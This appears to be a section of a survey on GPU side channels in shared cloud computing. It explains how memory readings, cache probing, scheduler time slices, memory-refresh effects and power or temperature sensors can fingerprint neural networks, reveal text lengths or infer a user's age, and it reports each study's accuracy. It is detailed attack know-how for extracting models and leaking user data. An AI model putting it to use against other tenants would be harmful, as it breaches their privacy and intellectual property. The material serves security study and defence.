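PyTorch, for example, has a caching allocator, which normally keeps the memory of tensors (arrays of numbers) that a program no longer needs and reuses it for later ones. According to PyTorch's documentation, nvidia-smi shows this unused memory as free only after the function empty_cache releases it for other GPU programs to use. PyTorch separately tracks the memory its tensors occupy and the memory it has reserved, but only the reserved memory affects what an outsider sees.

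PyTorch also requests memory in large blocks. By a long-standing default, it requests 20 MiB when a tensor needs between 1 and 10 MiB and no suitable block is free. The 3.06 MiB output from the earlier example would lower free memory by 20 MiB, and five more outputs of that size would fit into the same block without changing the free-memory reading. After the first few inputs, PyTorch has usually reserved enough memory for the whole network, and the reading stays flat as it processes more. This is consistent with the single release of memory that Gu and colleagues counted in GPT-Neo's inference run.

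Programs that don't use PyTorch may still hide their allocations, because CUDA has memory pools of its own, which NVIDIA's *Stream-Ordered Memory Allocator* describes.

vLLM goes further and reserves the memory for its KV cache before it accepts any requests. An administrator sets the share of the GPU's memory that vLLM may use, and the cache gets what remains of this share after the weights and other overheads. If the share is 90% of an 80 GB GPU, vLLM takes 72 GB in total. A model with 16 GB of weights leaves up to 56 GB for the cache, and one with 40 GB leaves up to 32 GB, but a spy who arrives later sees 72 GB in use either way. So the reading hides both the length of the text and the size of the model.

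A spy who is already on the GPU when the server starts can learn more. vLLM loads the weights and then works out how large the cache can be, so free memory falls in two stages, and the first gives a rough size for the model. *MEMENTO* (2026) measured caches on a GPU with 192 GB and found that their sizes matched predictions to within 6–10% after allowing for the weights and about 6–16 GB of overhead. An overhead of 16 GB is as large as an 8-billion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight, so a spy who saw only total memory use couldn't estimate the size of the weights very closely. The spy would also have to be on the right GPU when the server starts, and servers may run for days between starts.

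Reserving memory in advance prevents other tenants from seeing how much of the cache is in use, unless they can read the server's own statistics. vLLM reports the fraction of the reserved cache in use. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* compared this figure, sampled every 20 milliseconds, with the number of tokens in 40 single requests. The median ratio of measured to expected use was 1.0019, and the excess averaged at most 7.6 tokens, about what one would expect from a server that fills its cache in blocks of 16 tokens. An operator who leaves these statistics open to other tenants therefore reveals text lengths to them.

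Even without a reserved cache, peak memory can reveal little about how a model works. *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass the text through the same layers several times and can store keys and values for only some of the passes. Storing two sets instead of three cuts the calculated cache from 288 to 192 KiB per token. Storing fewer sets also lowered the measured peak during decoding, but by less than the standard deviation of either measurement. The peak also included temporary results and allocator overhead. The researchers measured their own program, so a spy who had to separate it from other tenants' programs would do no better.

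### Identifying models on small devices

Memory readings have worked better on small computers that run one model at a time. *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which manufacturers build into devices such as robots and cameras. The CPU and GPU on these boards share one memory, so there is no separate figure for GPU memory. The spy recorded total memory use and the load on the CPU and GPU by running tegrastats, a monitoring tool that comes with the boards, without administrator rights.

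In each run, the victim program loaded an image, loaded a model and its weights, and classified the image. Patwari and colleagues recorded 400 runs for each of eight families of image networks, sampling memory use about every 1.6 milliseconds. They kept the middle eight seconds of each run and rescaled the values to between 0 and 1, so the classifier's input kept the shape of the memory curve but not its absolute height.

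On the Jetson Nano, the classifier identified the right family in 99% of runs when it had trained on the same variants of the networks. It was 87.2% accurate on variants missing from its training data, such as ResNet-34 after training on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. Memory readings alone gave over 98% accuracy on known variants, compared with 94.2% for GPU load and 89.2% for CPU load. But CPU load helped distinguish DenseNet from other families with similar memory curves.

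The classifier was much less reliable when anything else changed on the board. The table shows its accuracy with all three readings and no retraining.

| Condition on the Jetson Nano | Known variants | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Victim runs alone | 99% | 87.2% |
| New final layer and smaller images | 71.7% | 82.4% |
| Another program encrypts 10 MB of data | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Another program encrypts 50 MB of data | 42.6% | 38.6% |
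| Another program encrypts 100 MB of data | 16.9% | 21.4% |

A background job that used 100 MB reduced the attack's accuracy to close to 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing among eight families. Patwari and colleagues point out that such a job would also slow the victim and is unlikely on such a small device. On a shared server, though, changes of 100 MB are routine. Patwari and colleagues trained their classifier on data without background jobs, and one trained on data with such noise might be more accurate under these conditions.

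The attack also worked on two larger Jetson boards, but each board needed its own training data. It probably recognised how the victim program started up more than how the network ran. Classifying one image takes much less than eight seconds even on a Jetson Nano, so most of each recording must come from loading software and weights. A spy would have few chances to observe this loading on a camera that loads its model once and then runs for weeks.

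Still, knowing a model's family helps an attacker fool it. Patwari and colleagues altered images slightly to make a DenseNet misclassify them. The DenseNet's accuracy fell from 83% to 51% when they prepared the images with networks from the wrong family, and to 28% when they used three DenseNets, one with the same architecture as the victim.

### Unified memory exposes individual layers

Before running a network, a program normally copies the weights to the GPU. With unified memory, it can instead use one set of addresses for CPU and GPU memory, and data moves only when needed. If the GPU tries to use a page (a small block of memory) that isn't in its own memory, it triggers a page fault. The driver then makes the page available, moving the data from CPU memory if it is there. Memory traffic therefore follows the network layer by layer.

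*Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) describes the page faults and data transfers that each type of layer causes in Darknet, an open-source neural network framework. A convolution or fully connected layer causes page faults when it first writes its output, and more when it first reads its weights, which the driver has to move from the CPU's memory. A pooling layer writes a new output but has no weights, so it causes faults without transfers. Batch normalisation and activation layers work on an output that is already on the GPU, so they cause neither faults nor transfers.

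The amount of data moved also gives the size of a convolution's filters. For example, 3 × 3 filters with 64 input and 64 output channels contain 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, or 147,456 bytes at four bytes each. Wang and colleagues found that the amount the driver moved nearly matched the size calculated this way.

They then compared the signals' usefulness by dividing each signal's variation between layers by its variation between repeated runs. A high score means that the signal distinguishes layers reliably. The amount of data moved scored 437, compared with about 17 for kernel running time and 3 for reads from GPU memory. Running time is less reliable here than usual because page faults interrupt the kernels.

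Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on randomly generated designs to recover whole networks, then tested it on eight known ones, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101. They scored each result by how many layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to get the true sequence. The delay from page faults alone gave an accuracy of about 50%, as did the amount of data moved. Accuracy was much higher when they combined both with the time the moves took, reaching at least 80% on the smaller networks. Adding reads and writes in the L2 cache, which helped to distinguish the layers that cause no page faults, raised the average to about 95%, equivalent to five corrections in a sequence of 100 layers.

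Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker with physical access who could monitor the PCIe link between CPU and GPU, and they imitated that monitoring with performance counters. They also had to modify Darknet to use unified memory, because they knew of no published networks that did. The result shows how much data movement could reveal, but not that a tenant running ordinary software could observe it. Later attacks come closer to showing that, including *PAGE404* (2026), which exploits hardware that helps move pages between CPU and GPU memory.

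### Combining memory with a second signal

On its own, the amount of GPU memory in use mainly gives an upper limit on the size of a network's weights, which can rule out larger models. An attacker who watches a model load may be able to identify it from a short list. Finding the order and kinds of layers usually requires another signal, unless the program allocates memory layer by layer. Finding text lengths also usually requires another signal if the server reserves its cache memory in advance.

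Timing could supply the number of layers. The layers of a transformer run in a repeating pattern, and a spy who counts the repetitions can combine the count with the memory total. If the layers take M bytes at two bytes per weight, and there are L of them, then M = 24Ld², so

d = √(M / 24L).

If a network's weights take up 12.885 GB, 32 layers would imply a width of 4,096, and 48 layers a width of about 3,344. Even with the layer count, a spy would still have to know the number format and that the layers have the standard proportions, and would have to see the weights load separately from everything else.

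Some newer attacks observe which parts of its memory a program uses, rather than how much it has reserved. *SparLeak* (2026) targets language models with sparse attention, which read only selected parts of the KV cache for each new token. The selection depends on the text, so the pattern of pages the model reads can reveal properties of the prompt and even tokens of the answer. Reserving the cache in advance doesn't hide this pattern, since the model still has to read the pages. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a program on a second GPU and timed its reads to detect how many pages of the server's main memory a victim used.

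## What can a program learn by timing its own work on a shared GPU?

A spy program that can't read performance counters can still time its own work. It runs a small task repeatedly while the victim program runs. If the task takes 10 microseconds on an idle GPU but now takes 14, another program was probably using hardware the task needed. Researchers call this competition for shared hardware "contention", and measuring it requires no special privileges.

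The spy can infer little about the cause of a single delay, so it picks a task that depends mainly on one part of the GPU, such as a cache or the scheduler. It records how the delay changes over time and feeds this trace to a classifier.

### Probing the shared L2 cache

The standard way to spy on a cache is Prime+Probe. The spy fills part of the cache with its own data, waits for the victim to run, and then times how long it takes to read the data again. A slow read means the victim has pushed that data out. *Generic and Automated Drive-by GPU Cache Attacks from the Browser* (Giner, Czerny and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the L2 cache of a single graphics card.

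A cache consists of many small sets, and each memory address belongs to one of them, so the spy can also learn from a slow read which set the victim used. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, a set in the L2 cache holds 16 lines of 128 bytes. NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses belong to which set, so attackers find out by testing which addresses push each other out.

Giner and colleagues ran their spy program from a web page, using a browser interface called WebGPU. WebGPU gave them no precise clock, so they had one GPU thread count continuously while another read memory, and used the count as the time. On NVIDIA cards, the program detected keystrokes with F1 scores of 82–98%. It also took six minutes to recover the key of an encryption service running on the GPU.

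*Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) points out that timing is less reliable on a GPU than on a CPU. A GPU's timer counts clock cycles, and the clock speed of an RTX 3080 varies between 210 and 2,100 MHz. Reading data from the L2 cache takes about 530 cycles at full speed, but reading data that is not in the cache takes about the same number at around 550 MHz. A spy program that measures 530 cycles therefore can't tell whether the data was in the L2 cache.

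Invalidate+Compare avoids the problem by checking values instead of times. It relies on the discard instruction, which NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere generation, to remove a line from the L2 cache without saving it to memory. Suppose an address in memory holds 0. The spy writes a 1 there, and at first the 1 exists only in the cache. If the victim then runs and its data pushes the line out, the GPU saves the 1 to memory. When the spy runs again, it discards the line and reads the address. It reads 1 if the victim used this set, and 0 if the line was still in the cache, because the discard then destroyed the only copy of the 1.

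This yes-or-no answer was nearly useless because an ordinary program can touch almost every set in one time slice. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the spy write seven lines in each set and count how many the victim had displaced, which gives a contention level from 0 to 7.

The spy program identified 50 websites with over 98% accuracy on each of three consumer cards. Accuracy was still 97.7% when the researchers trained the classifier on one computer and tested it on another with the same GPU model from a different manufacturer. It fell to 82.4% after a week, when many pages had new content. The program also recognised letters that a user tapped on an on-screen keyboard, with 98.1% accuracy on an RTX 3080 but only 67.7% on an RTX 4060, where it monitored 1,472 of the 12,288 cache sets.

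Neither study attacked a neural network, and a large one would probably be difficult to attack. A program that reads memory at 500 GB/s moves 1 GB in two milliseconds, which is 200 times the capacity of the RTX 3080's 5 MB L2 cache. Every cache set would then show the highest level, whatever the network was doing. A small network that mostly fits in the cache should produce a clearer signal.

Partly for this reason, Jin and colleagues targeted the translation lookaside buffers (TLBs) instead. These store recent translations from a program's addresses to physical memory. On the A10 GPU, the largest TLB has 2,048 entries. With 2 MB pages, each entry covers 32 MB, so the whole TLB covers 64 GB and a victim can't easily fill it. By probing the TLBs, the spy learns only which large regions of memory the victim used, but this was enough to identify websites with up to 91% accuracy and to reveal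 hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2, again by spying on graphics programs.

Cache probing has revealed information about neural networks when the spy could run at the same time as the victim. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) describes how a spy on one GPU inferred the number of neurons in a hidden layer by probing another GPU's L2 cache. *SLAC* (2026) targets Apple chips, whose CPU and GPU share a cache. A spy on the CPU monitors the GPU's lookups in the table that a language model uses to convert tokens into vectors.

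### Measuring the victim's time slices

Kim and colleagues built a spy program that needs to share almost nothing with the victim except time on the GPU. Its kernel is a single thread that runs an empty loop for a chosen time. The loop reads no memory and barely uses the compute units, so the victim can hardly slow it by competing for them. The loop finishes late mainly when the scheduler interrupts it to run another program.

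To measure the delay, the spy places a CUDA event, a kind of time stamp, before and after the kernel. Events have a resolution of 0.5 microseconds, and the time between them includes periods when another program has the GPU. On the Ada Lovelace generation, the timer inside a kernel stops during those periods.

Kim and colleagues first measured how long a time slice can last, because NVIDIA hasn't fully disclosed this. They ran loops of 0.5 to 10 ms next to a program that repeated a matrix multiplication of about 1.8 ms. Loops of up to 2 ms took no longer than on an idle GPU. A 2.5 ms loop took about 2 ms longer, which they attribute to one multiplication plus 0.2 ms of overhead. The delay grew again at 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 ms. When they increased the loop length in finer steps, the first jump appeared at 2.1 ms, so a program can keep the GPU for about 2 ms before another program runs. The limit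 was the same on all three generations of GPU in the study.

A 2.5 ms loop therefore takes two turns, one of about 2.1 ms and one of about 0.4 ms, with one slice of the victim's work in between. This explains the attack's name, TIMESLICE-SANDWICH. If the elapsed time is E and the victim's slice lasts V, both in milliseconds, then

E = 2.5 + V + 0.2, so V = E − 2.7.

An elapsed time of 3.2 ms means the victim had the GPU for 0.5 ms, and 4.5 ms means 1.8 ms. The victim gives up the GPU early when it has no more work waiting, so a series of readings shows its longer and shorter bursts of work. The readings are less clear if a single victim kernel exceeds the limit. The scheduler splits a 3 ms kernel into slices of about 2.1 and 0.9 ms, and the spy may measure either. Longer loops make this worse because each reading then combines two or three slices.

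### How well slice lengths identify a network

Kim and colleagues used 20 image networks, which trained in PyTorch on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They ran the experiment on three consumer cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090, and adjusted the spy's loop to each. For every network, the spy recorded 100 passes through 4,000 photographs to train an LSTM classifier, and another 50 for each test. (The paper gives the number of training recordings as 20,000, but 100 for each of 20 networks makes 2,000.) The classifier's F1 score averaged 94.40% over familiar and new photographs, and was at least 93.5% on every card.

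Each of these victims shared the GPU only with the spy. Kim and colleagues then ran one, two or three copies of a small benchmark program as background load on the RTX 4090. The table shows the F1 score for each combination of background load during training and during the attack.

| Background programs when training the classifier | 1 during the attack | 2 during the attack | 3 during the attack |
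|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| 2 | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| 3 | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

When the load was the same in both phases, the average score was 85.87%, so the classifier can largely learn to ignore a steady background. A change in load between phases lowered the score much more, to about 50% in the worst case. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could check the number of running processes with nvidia-smi and adapt to it. That would help if the load stayed constant and resembled the one in training. The background programs were all copies of one benchmark, and real tenants' jobs would vary much more.

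Training is also a convenient target because the network repeats the same computation thousands of times, giving the attacker many chances to measure it, whereas a request to a language model may be over in seconds. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) still used the same kind of probe on a language-model agent running on an A100. The probing raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. A customer could well notice this delay, but might attribute it to another customer's ordinary workload.

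### What MPS changes

MPS stops the attack on neural networks but not the one on browsers. CUDA programs that use MPS share one context, so the scheduler doesn't switch between them. When Kim and colleagues turned MPS on, the matrix multiplication no longer delayed the spy in 2 ms steps. But graphics programs that use interfaces such as OpenGL can't use MPS. The GPU still alternates between them and the CUDA programs, so the spy could still measure Chrome's time slices. It identified 200 websites with an average accuracy of 93.56% with MPS and 92.11% without it.

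Most existing defences don't help against this channel, since the spy neither reads counters nor depends on the cache. Kim and colleagues propose making CUDA events less precise, changing the limit on slices while the GPU is running, or giving every program slices of equal length. Equal slices would work only if the GPU sat idle whenever a program finished early, because otherwise the next program's turn would still come sooner. Operators share GPUs to avoid wasting capacity, and this idle time would waste some of it.

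### Faster channels between programs that run together

Under MPS, a spy can run on the same SM as the victim at the same time, so it can measure delays far shorter than a time slice. Two recent studies found new channels of this kind.

*Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) examines the part of each SM that handles reads and writes. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, so one load instruction can request 32 different addresses. The SM's fast memory has 32 banks. If several threads need different words from the same bank, the hardware serves them one after another. For loads that go through the L1 cache, the hardware must also check whether each cache line is present. Four lookup units share this work, and each can check one line per cycle.

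On the A100 and H100, a load of four bytes per thread that finds its data in the L1 cache takes

32 + (T − 1) + 2(b − 1) cycles,

where T is the number of lines that the busiest lookup unit has to check and b is the number of different words needed from the busiest bank. With 32 threads, the time ranges from 32 cycles to 125. These figures are for a program running alone. When two programs share an SM, their loads also have to wait for each other, and each program can measure the delay in its own loads.

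Han and Talbot used this to build a covert channel between two MPS processes. With a sender and a receiver on every SM, it carried 20 megabits per second on a V100, 27 on an A100 and 44 on an H100, with fewer than 1% of bits wrong. At 44 megabits per second, two cooperating programs could transfer the weights of GPT-Neo 1.3B in about eight minutes.

Han and Talbot also recovered a complete encryption key, but they did this by timing the encryption kernel directly, not by spying on it from another program. The key leaks because it determines which table entries the GPU reads. An ordinary matrix multiplication reads the same addresses whatever the weights are, so this channel would be more likely to reveal a layer's dimensions than its weights. They didn't test this or try to identify a neural network.

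Their other attack would affect neural networks more directly. A single warp that keeps the load/store unit busy can block the loads of a program that starts later on the same SM. On the A100, one such warp made a matrix multiplication from NVIDIA's library up to 750 times slower. *Leaky DNN* slowed its victim on purpose to get more readings per layer. A milder version of this attack might do the same, but a 750-fold slowdown would be easy to notice.

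The second channel comes from a safety feature in memory chips. Reading one row of a chip very often can flip bits in the rows next to it, a flaw known as Rowhammer that attackers can exploit. Newer chips therefore have refresh management, which counts how often programs open rows in each part of a memory bank and refreshes the neighbouring rows when the count gets high. If the count reaches a maximum, that part of the bank accepts no more requests until a refresh lowers the count.

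All programs with data in the same part of a bank share one count. *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a spy can detect the victim's memory traffic by repeatedly reading its own data in that part of the bank, because its reads take several times longer when the bank is blocked. The spy has to keep its data out of the caches so that every read reaches the memory chip.

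Two programs used one bank as a covert channel and exchanged 44 to 55 kilobytes per second. A spy program that watched 64 banks distinguished 20 CUDA programs with F1 scores between 88.6% and 95.4%, depending on the card. Those 20 were benchmarks and code samples. None was a neural network, though one multiplies matrices with the hardware that neural networks use. The spy program also recognised which of 40 characters the 3D graphics program Blender was drawing, with scores of 94.3% to 98.3%.

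Nazaraliyev and colleagues could no longer detect a blocked bank after three microseconds, so the signal would normally disappear before a time-sliced spy program could run. They assumed that MPS was on. Their desktop cards all had GDDR6 memory, whereas data-centre GPUs such as the A100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The HBM3 standard also includes refresh management, but manufacturers implement it differently, and the results may not apply to HBM.

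### Choosing between speed and access

| Channel | What the spy and victim must share | How often the spy gets a reading | What disturbs it | Result on neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache (Invalidate+Compare) | L2 cache, in alternating turns | Once per turn, usually every few milliseconds | Victims that use far more data than the cache holds | None |
| Time slices (TIMESLICE-SANDWICH) | Time on the GPU | About every 3–5 ms | Changes in the number of other programs | 94.40% F1 for 20 image networks in training |
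| Load/store unit | The same SM at the same moment | Every few microseconds | Other programs' loads on that SM | None |
| Refresh management | The same part of a memory bank at the same moment | About 300,000 samples per second | Other programs' use of that part of the bank | None |

The two fastest of the four channels need the closest sharing because they depend on MPS, which strangers in a cloud are less likely to share. Time slicing is the default, and the channel that exploits it is the only one researchers have shown to work on neural networks.

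But time slices are too coarse to show most individual layers. If a network's kernels take 20 microseconds each, a 2 ms slice contains 100 of them, and the spy gets only their total duration. It can recognise a network whose timing pattern it has recorded, but would struggle to work out the layers of an unfamiliar one. A spy that takes 300,000 samples per second would get about six during each of those kernels, which might be enough to find the boundaries between layers if the kernels cause enough memory traffic to trigger refreshes.

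## What do power, temperature and clock readings give away?

Unlike the timing channels, power and temperature readings don't require the spy to run anything on the GPU. The sensors cover the whole card, and a program can read them through NVML, but most current cards update the power reading only about ten times a second.

### What NVML reports, and how often

NVML reports a GPU's power, temperature, clock speeds and the total energy it has used. The power reading covers the GPU and associated circuitry such as memory, according to NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_power_usage*. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi lists administrator access as a requirement for changing clocks, power limits and the target temperature, but not for reading them.

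In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) switched a load on and off at known intervals on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs to work out how the power reading behaves. The table gives their results for drivers released after version 530.

| GPU | New value every | Each value averages |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta generations | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| Turing generation | 100 ms | 100 ms |
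| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| Other Ampere cards and Ada Lovelace, default reading | 100 ms | 1 second |
| Other Ampere cards and Ada Lovelace, "instant" reading | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| H100, default reading | 100 ms | 1 second |
| H100, "instant" reading | 100 ms | 25 ms |

An A100's power readings cover only a quarter of the time it is running. For one program that ran for 325 ms, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 W, depending on which parts of the program fell into the measured periods.

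A one-second power average has no gaps but blurs short events. If a request raises a GPU's power from 100 to 300 W for 50 ms, the average rises by only 10 W. A request that raises power from 100 to 200 W for 100 ms increases the average by the same amount. If a model produces 50 tokens a second, each average covers 50 tokens.

Yang and colleagues also found that power readings can be off by about 5% in either direction. The error is constant on one card but differs between cards, so a spy who compares readings from a single card can ignore it. But a workload that draws 200 W could read as 190 W on the attacker's card and 210 W on the victim's, which makes it harder to train a classifier in advance.

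Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, avoided the averaging by using NVML's energy counter. Subtracting one reading from a later one gives the total energy the GPU used in between. They measured their own models this way, and a spy with access to the counter could presumably measure someone else's.

The clock reading, by contrast, is a momentary sample, so a single reading can be far from the average. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports that an H100's clock moved between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz during one steady matrix multiplication, with a standard deviation of 32 MHz. The average of 100 independent samples would still be uncertain by about 3 MHz. Temperature changes more slowly than power or clock speed because the chip and its cooler take time to warm up.

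### From computation to power, and from power to time

Transistors use energy mainly when they switch. The power a chip spends on switching is roughly

P = a × C × V² × f,

where a is the share of transistors that switch in each clock cycle, C is their capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. The program determines a. A large matrix multiplication keeps the arithmetic units busy on every SM, while a kernel limited by memory bandwidth leaves many of them waiting but makes the memory chips work harder. Prefill is usually closer to the first case and decode to the second, so their power often differs. But the reading is a single sum, and different mixes of arithmetic and memory traffic can add up to the same number of watts.

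A GPU that reaches its power or temperature limit lowers its clock and voltage. If voltage falls in proportion to the clock, switching power falls with the cube of the clock speed. A workload that would exceed the power limit by 10% then lowers the clock by about 3%, and arithmetic on the chip takes about 3% longer. A program can measure this slowdown with a timer, without access to a sensor. The clock changes that made cache timing unreliable for Zhang and colleagues can therefore reveal information about the workload.

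*Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) describes this effect on CPUs and reports recovering an encryption key by timing a processor whose running time varied with power use because of its power limit. Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Hot Pixels*, then looked for the effect on GPUs by running one type of instruction at a time. They found that a chip usually reaches one of three limits (power, temperature or maximum clock speed), and that the other two measurements then reveal information about its work. The table compares division and multiplication on Apple's M1 chip in two computers.

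| | Clock | Power | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air, no fan: division | 0.89 GHz | 5.1 W | 92 °C |
| MacBook Air, no fan: multiplication | 0.96 GHz | 5.4 W | 92 °C |
| Mac Mini, with fan: division | 1.28 GHz | 11.9 W | 64 °C |
| Mac Mini, with fan: multiplication | 1.28 GHz | 10.5 W | 59 °C |

The MacBook Air has reached its temperature limit, so its clock speed differs between the two cases. The Mac Mini runs at full speed in both, and only its sensors show a difference.

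Separate graphics cards behaved similarly. An AMD RX 6600 reached its 100 W power limit and ran at about 2.5 GHz for additions but 2.16 GHz for integer divisions. A loop with a fixed number of cycles would take 16% longer at the lower speed. A well-cooled NVIDIA RTX 3060 stayed at 1.905 GHz throughout, so a spy would have had to read its power or temperature instead.

Taneja and colleagues showed that timing alone can be enough. They built a web page that applied a demanding image filter to content from another site. The colour of a pixel affected how much the chip slowed down, so the page recovered the image by timing the filter. They didn't try to identify neural networks. On a shared GPU, a spy using this method would also have to distinguish changes in clock speed from delays caused by other programs competing for the hardware.

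### Early evidence from ten image networks

*Deep Neural Exposure* (Arefin and Serwadda, 2021) tested whether power readings could identify a neural network on an ordinary Windows desktop. The attacker buys a program that contains a hidden network, feeds it images, and records the GPU's power draw. As in *EZClone*, the attacker controls the machine rather than sharing it with the victim.

Arefin and Serwadda ran ten well-known convolutional networks on an RTX 2060 and recorded six power readings, including separate ones for the chip, the memory and the power connectors. A random forest identified the network with 82.81% accuracy on 100 varied images and 73.57% on 100 pictures of cats and dogs, compared with 10% for guessing. They suggest that the varied inputs revealed more of each network's behaviour.

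The attack did worse on networks it had not seen. The researchers trained a classifier on seven of the networks and tested whether it could assign 32 variants to the right family. It was correct 42% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. The 32 variants included the seven training networks, so accuracy on new designs alone may well have been lower. When trained on examples of all 32, the classifier identified the exact variant 64.17% of the time.

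The monitoring tool saved 100 samples a second, but Yang and colleagues found that Turing cards like this one update their power reading only ten times a second. If the tool used the same sensor values, about nine in ten of its samples were repeats. The classifier would have had very little timing detail and would have had to rely mostly on how much power each network drew and how much that varied.

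### Energon: layers and attention heads from two sensors

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used nvidia-smi from an ordinary user account to read power and temperature seven times a second.

The first victim was a small transformer for translation, running on a GTX 1660 Ti laptop GPU. Its encoder reads the input sentence, and its decoder then writes the translation one word at a time. Power rose to about 6 W during encoding and then climbed in steps to 20 W during decoding. A convolutional network on the same card drew a steady 27.5 W. Adding encoder and decoder layers to the transformer produced more steps and a higher peak.

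Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the steps to the decoder having to process a longer text for each new word. This suggests that the model reprocessed much of the earlier text each time. A model with a KV cache avoids most of this work, so its steps should be flatter.

For the main experiments, the researchers switched to an A40, a data-centre GPU, and ran each model continuously for two minutes. They recorded 100 traces per model and used 80 of them to train a small convolutional network as the classifier. For their own models, the classifier first predicted the number of attention heads and then, among models with that many heads, the number of layers. For public models, it first predicted the model family.

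| What the classifier had to identify | Choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, nine custom language models | 8, 12, 16 or 32 | 100% |
| Layers, custom models with 16 heads | 12, 24, 32 or 48 | 96.25% |
| Layers, custom models with 8 or 32 heads | Two in each case | 100% |
| Family, eight public language models | T5, MarianMT, Meta or Google | 89% on average, 95% at best |
| Attention heads within the T5 family | 8, 12, 16 or 32 | 100% |
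| Layers within the Meta family | 12 or 24 | 100% |
| Family, eight public vision models | Google, Apple, Meta or Microsoft | 84.75% on average, 91.25% at best |
| Attention heads within a vision family | Two or three in each case | 100% |

The classifier almost certainly got these scores by recognising whole models, not by recovering their architecture. If a layer takes 1 ms, about 140 layers run between two readings, so the sensors cannot show where one layer ends and the next begins. They are also too slow to pick out individual attention heads. Over two minutes, models differ in how much power they draw and how fast they warm the card, and both tend to rise with model size. The four T5 models range from 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers to 24 of each, so a classifier that measured only their size could still get the number of heads right. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test the classifier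 on a combination of heads and layers that was missing from the training data.

The attack remained fairly accurate when other programs were running on the GPU. With a matrix multiplication running alongside the victim, average accuracy was 89.25% for the family, 92% for Meta's models and 87% for T5. Running three or four programs at once reduced accuracy only slightly. The background programs were of a few known kinds, which is an easier test than an unpredictable mix of customers' programs.

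Temperature may be less useful in practice than in the experiment. The researchers let the GPU cool to 28 °C before recording each trace. They argue that a real attacker wouldn't need this cooling step because a service runs its model continuously. But a card that has been busy for hours is already warm, so its temperature trace would lack the gradual rise that the classifier learned.

The paper's threat model places the attacker and victim in separate VMs, each with its own MIG instance. The experiments used a GTX 1660 Ti and an A40, neither of which supports MIG, so they did not test that arrangement.

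### One reading a second is enough to detect training

It is easier to tell whether a GPU is training a network at all. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* does this with NVML readings taken once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded about 117 GPU-hours of training, inference and other work on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Their random forest distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy was almost the same with 5 seconds of readings as with 30.

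Training stands out partly because it takes more computation. After a network processes its input, training runs a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as processing the input. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as inference.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes this detection as reliable when the operator is not trying to mislead the monitor. On undisguised workloads, a classifier trained on eight GPU models was more than 99% accurate even on a ninth, but one trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

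The result is a useful measure of how much information slow sensors carry. But detecting whether a GPU is training takes at most one bit of information, far less than recognising one model among many. The monitor also had readings from a GPU that one operator used for known purposes, rather than readings that combined the activity of several unrelated users.

### Inferring a user's age from the whole card's power

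In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), Fu, Liu and colleagues used power readings to learn about a user instead of a model. Some newer language models replace the KV cache in some of their layers with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that changes with every token. Text a user entered earlier can still affect this state after the conversation has moved on.

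The victim, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, is also a mixture-of-experts model. In each of its 40 expert layers, a router sends every token to six of many small sub-networks called experts. The recurrent state affects the routing, so the same public text can activate different experts for different users.

To make this visible, the researchers processed eight public tokens in a batch of 16 sessions. Fifteen were copies of a known "anchor" session and one belonged to the victim. The anchor copies all chose the same experts, which gave 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 groups of expert computations. Each expert used only by the victim's session added another group. In a test with 32 victims, these experts added 209 to 465 groups, or 11–24%.

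The extra groups made the batch take longer, and the GPU's power stayed high until it finished. The researchers repeated the work so that each run lasted around half a minute and the average difference was about 1.1 seconds, which a sensor that updates ten times a second can measure. An unprivileged program read the power of the whole A100 while the victim ran in a MIG instance. It estimated when each run ended and compared this with a run that contained only anchors. It did this with four different anchors, and a model trained on other people then converted the four differences into an age.

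Across 60 synthetic authors, the average error was 7.78 years, compared with 11.33 years for always guessing the median age from the training data. These runs isolated the effect of the recurrent state and took 320 seconds of measurement per author. In a second experiment, the sessions kept all their stored data, and one client both sent the requests and read the power. The error rose to 9.64 years, only a little better than the median guess.

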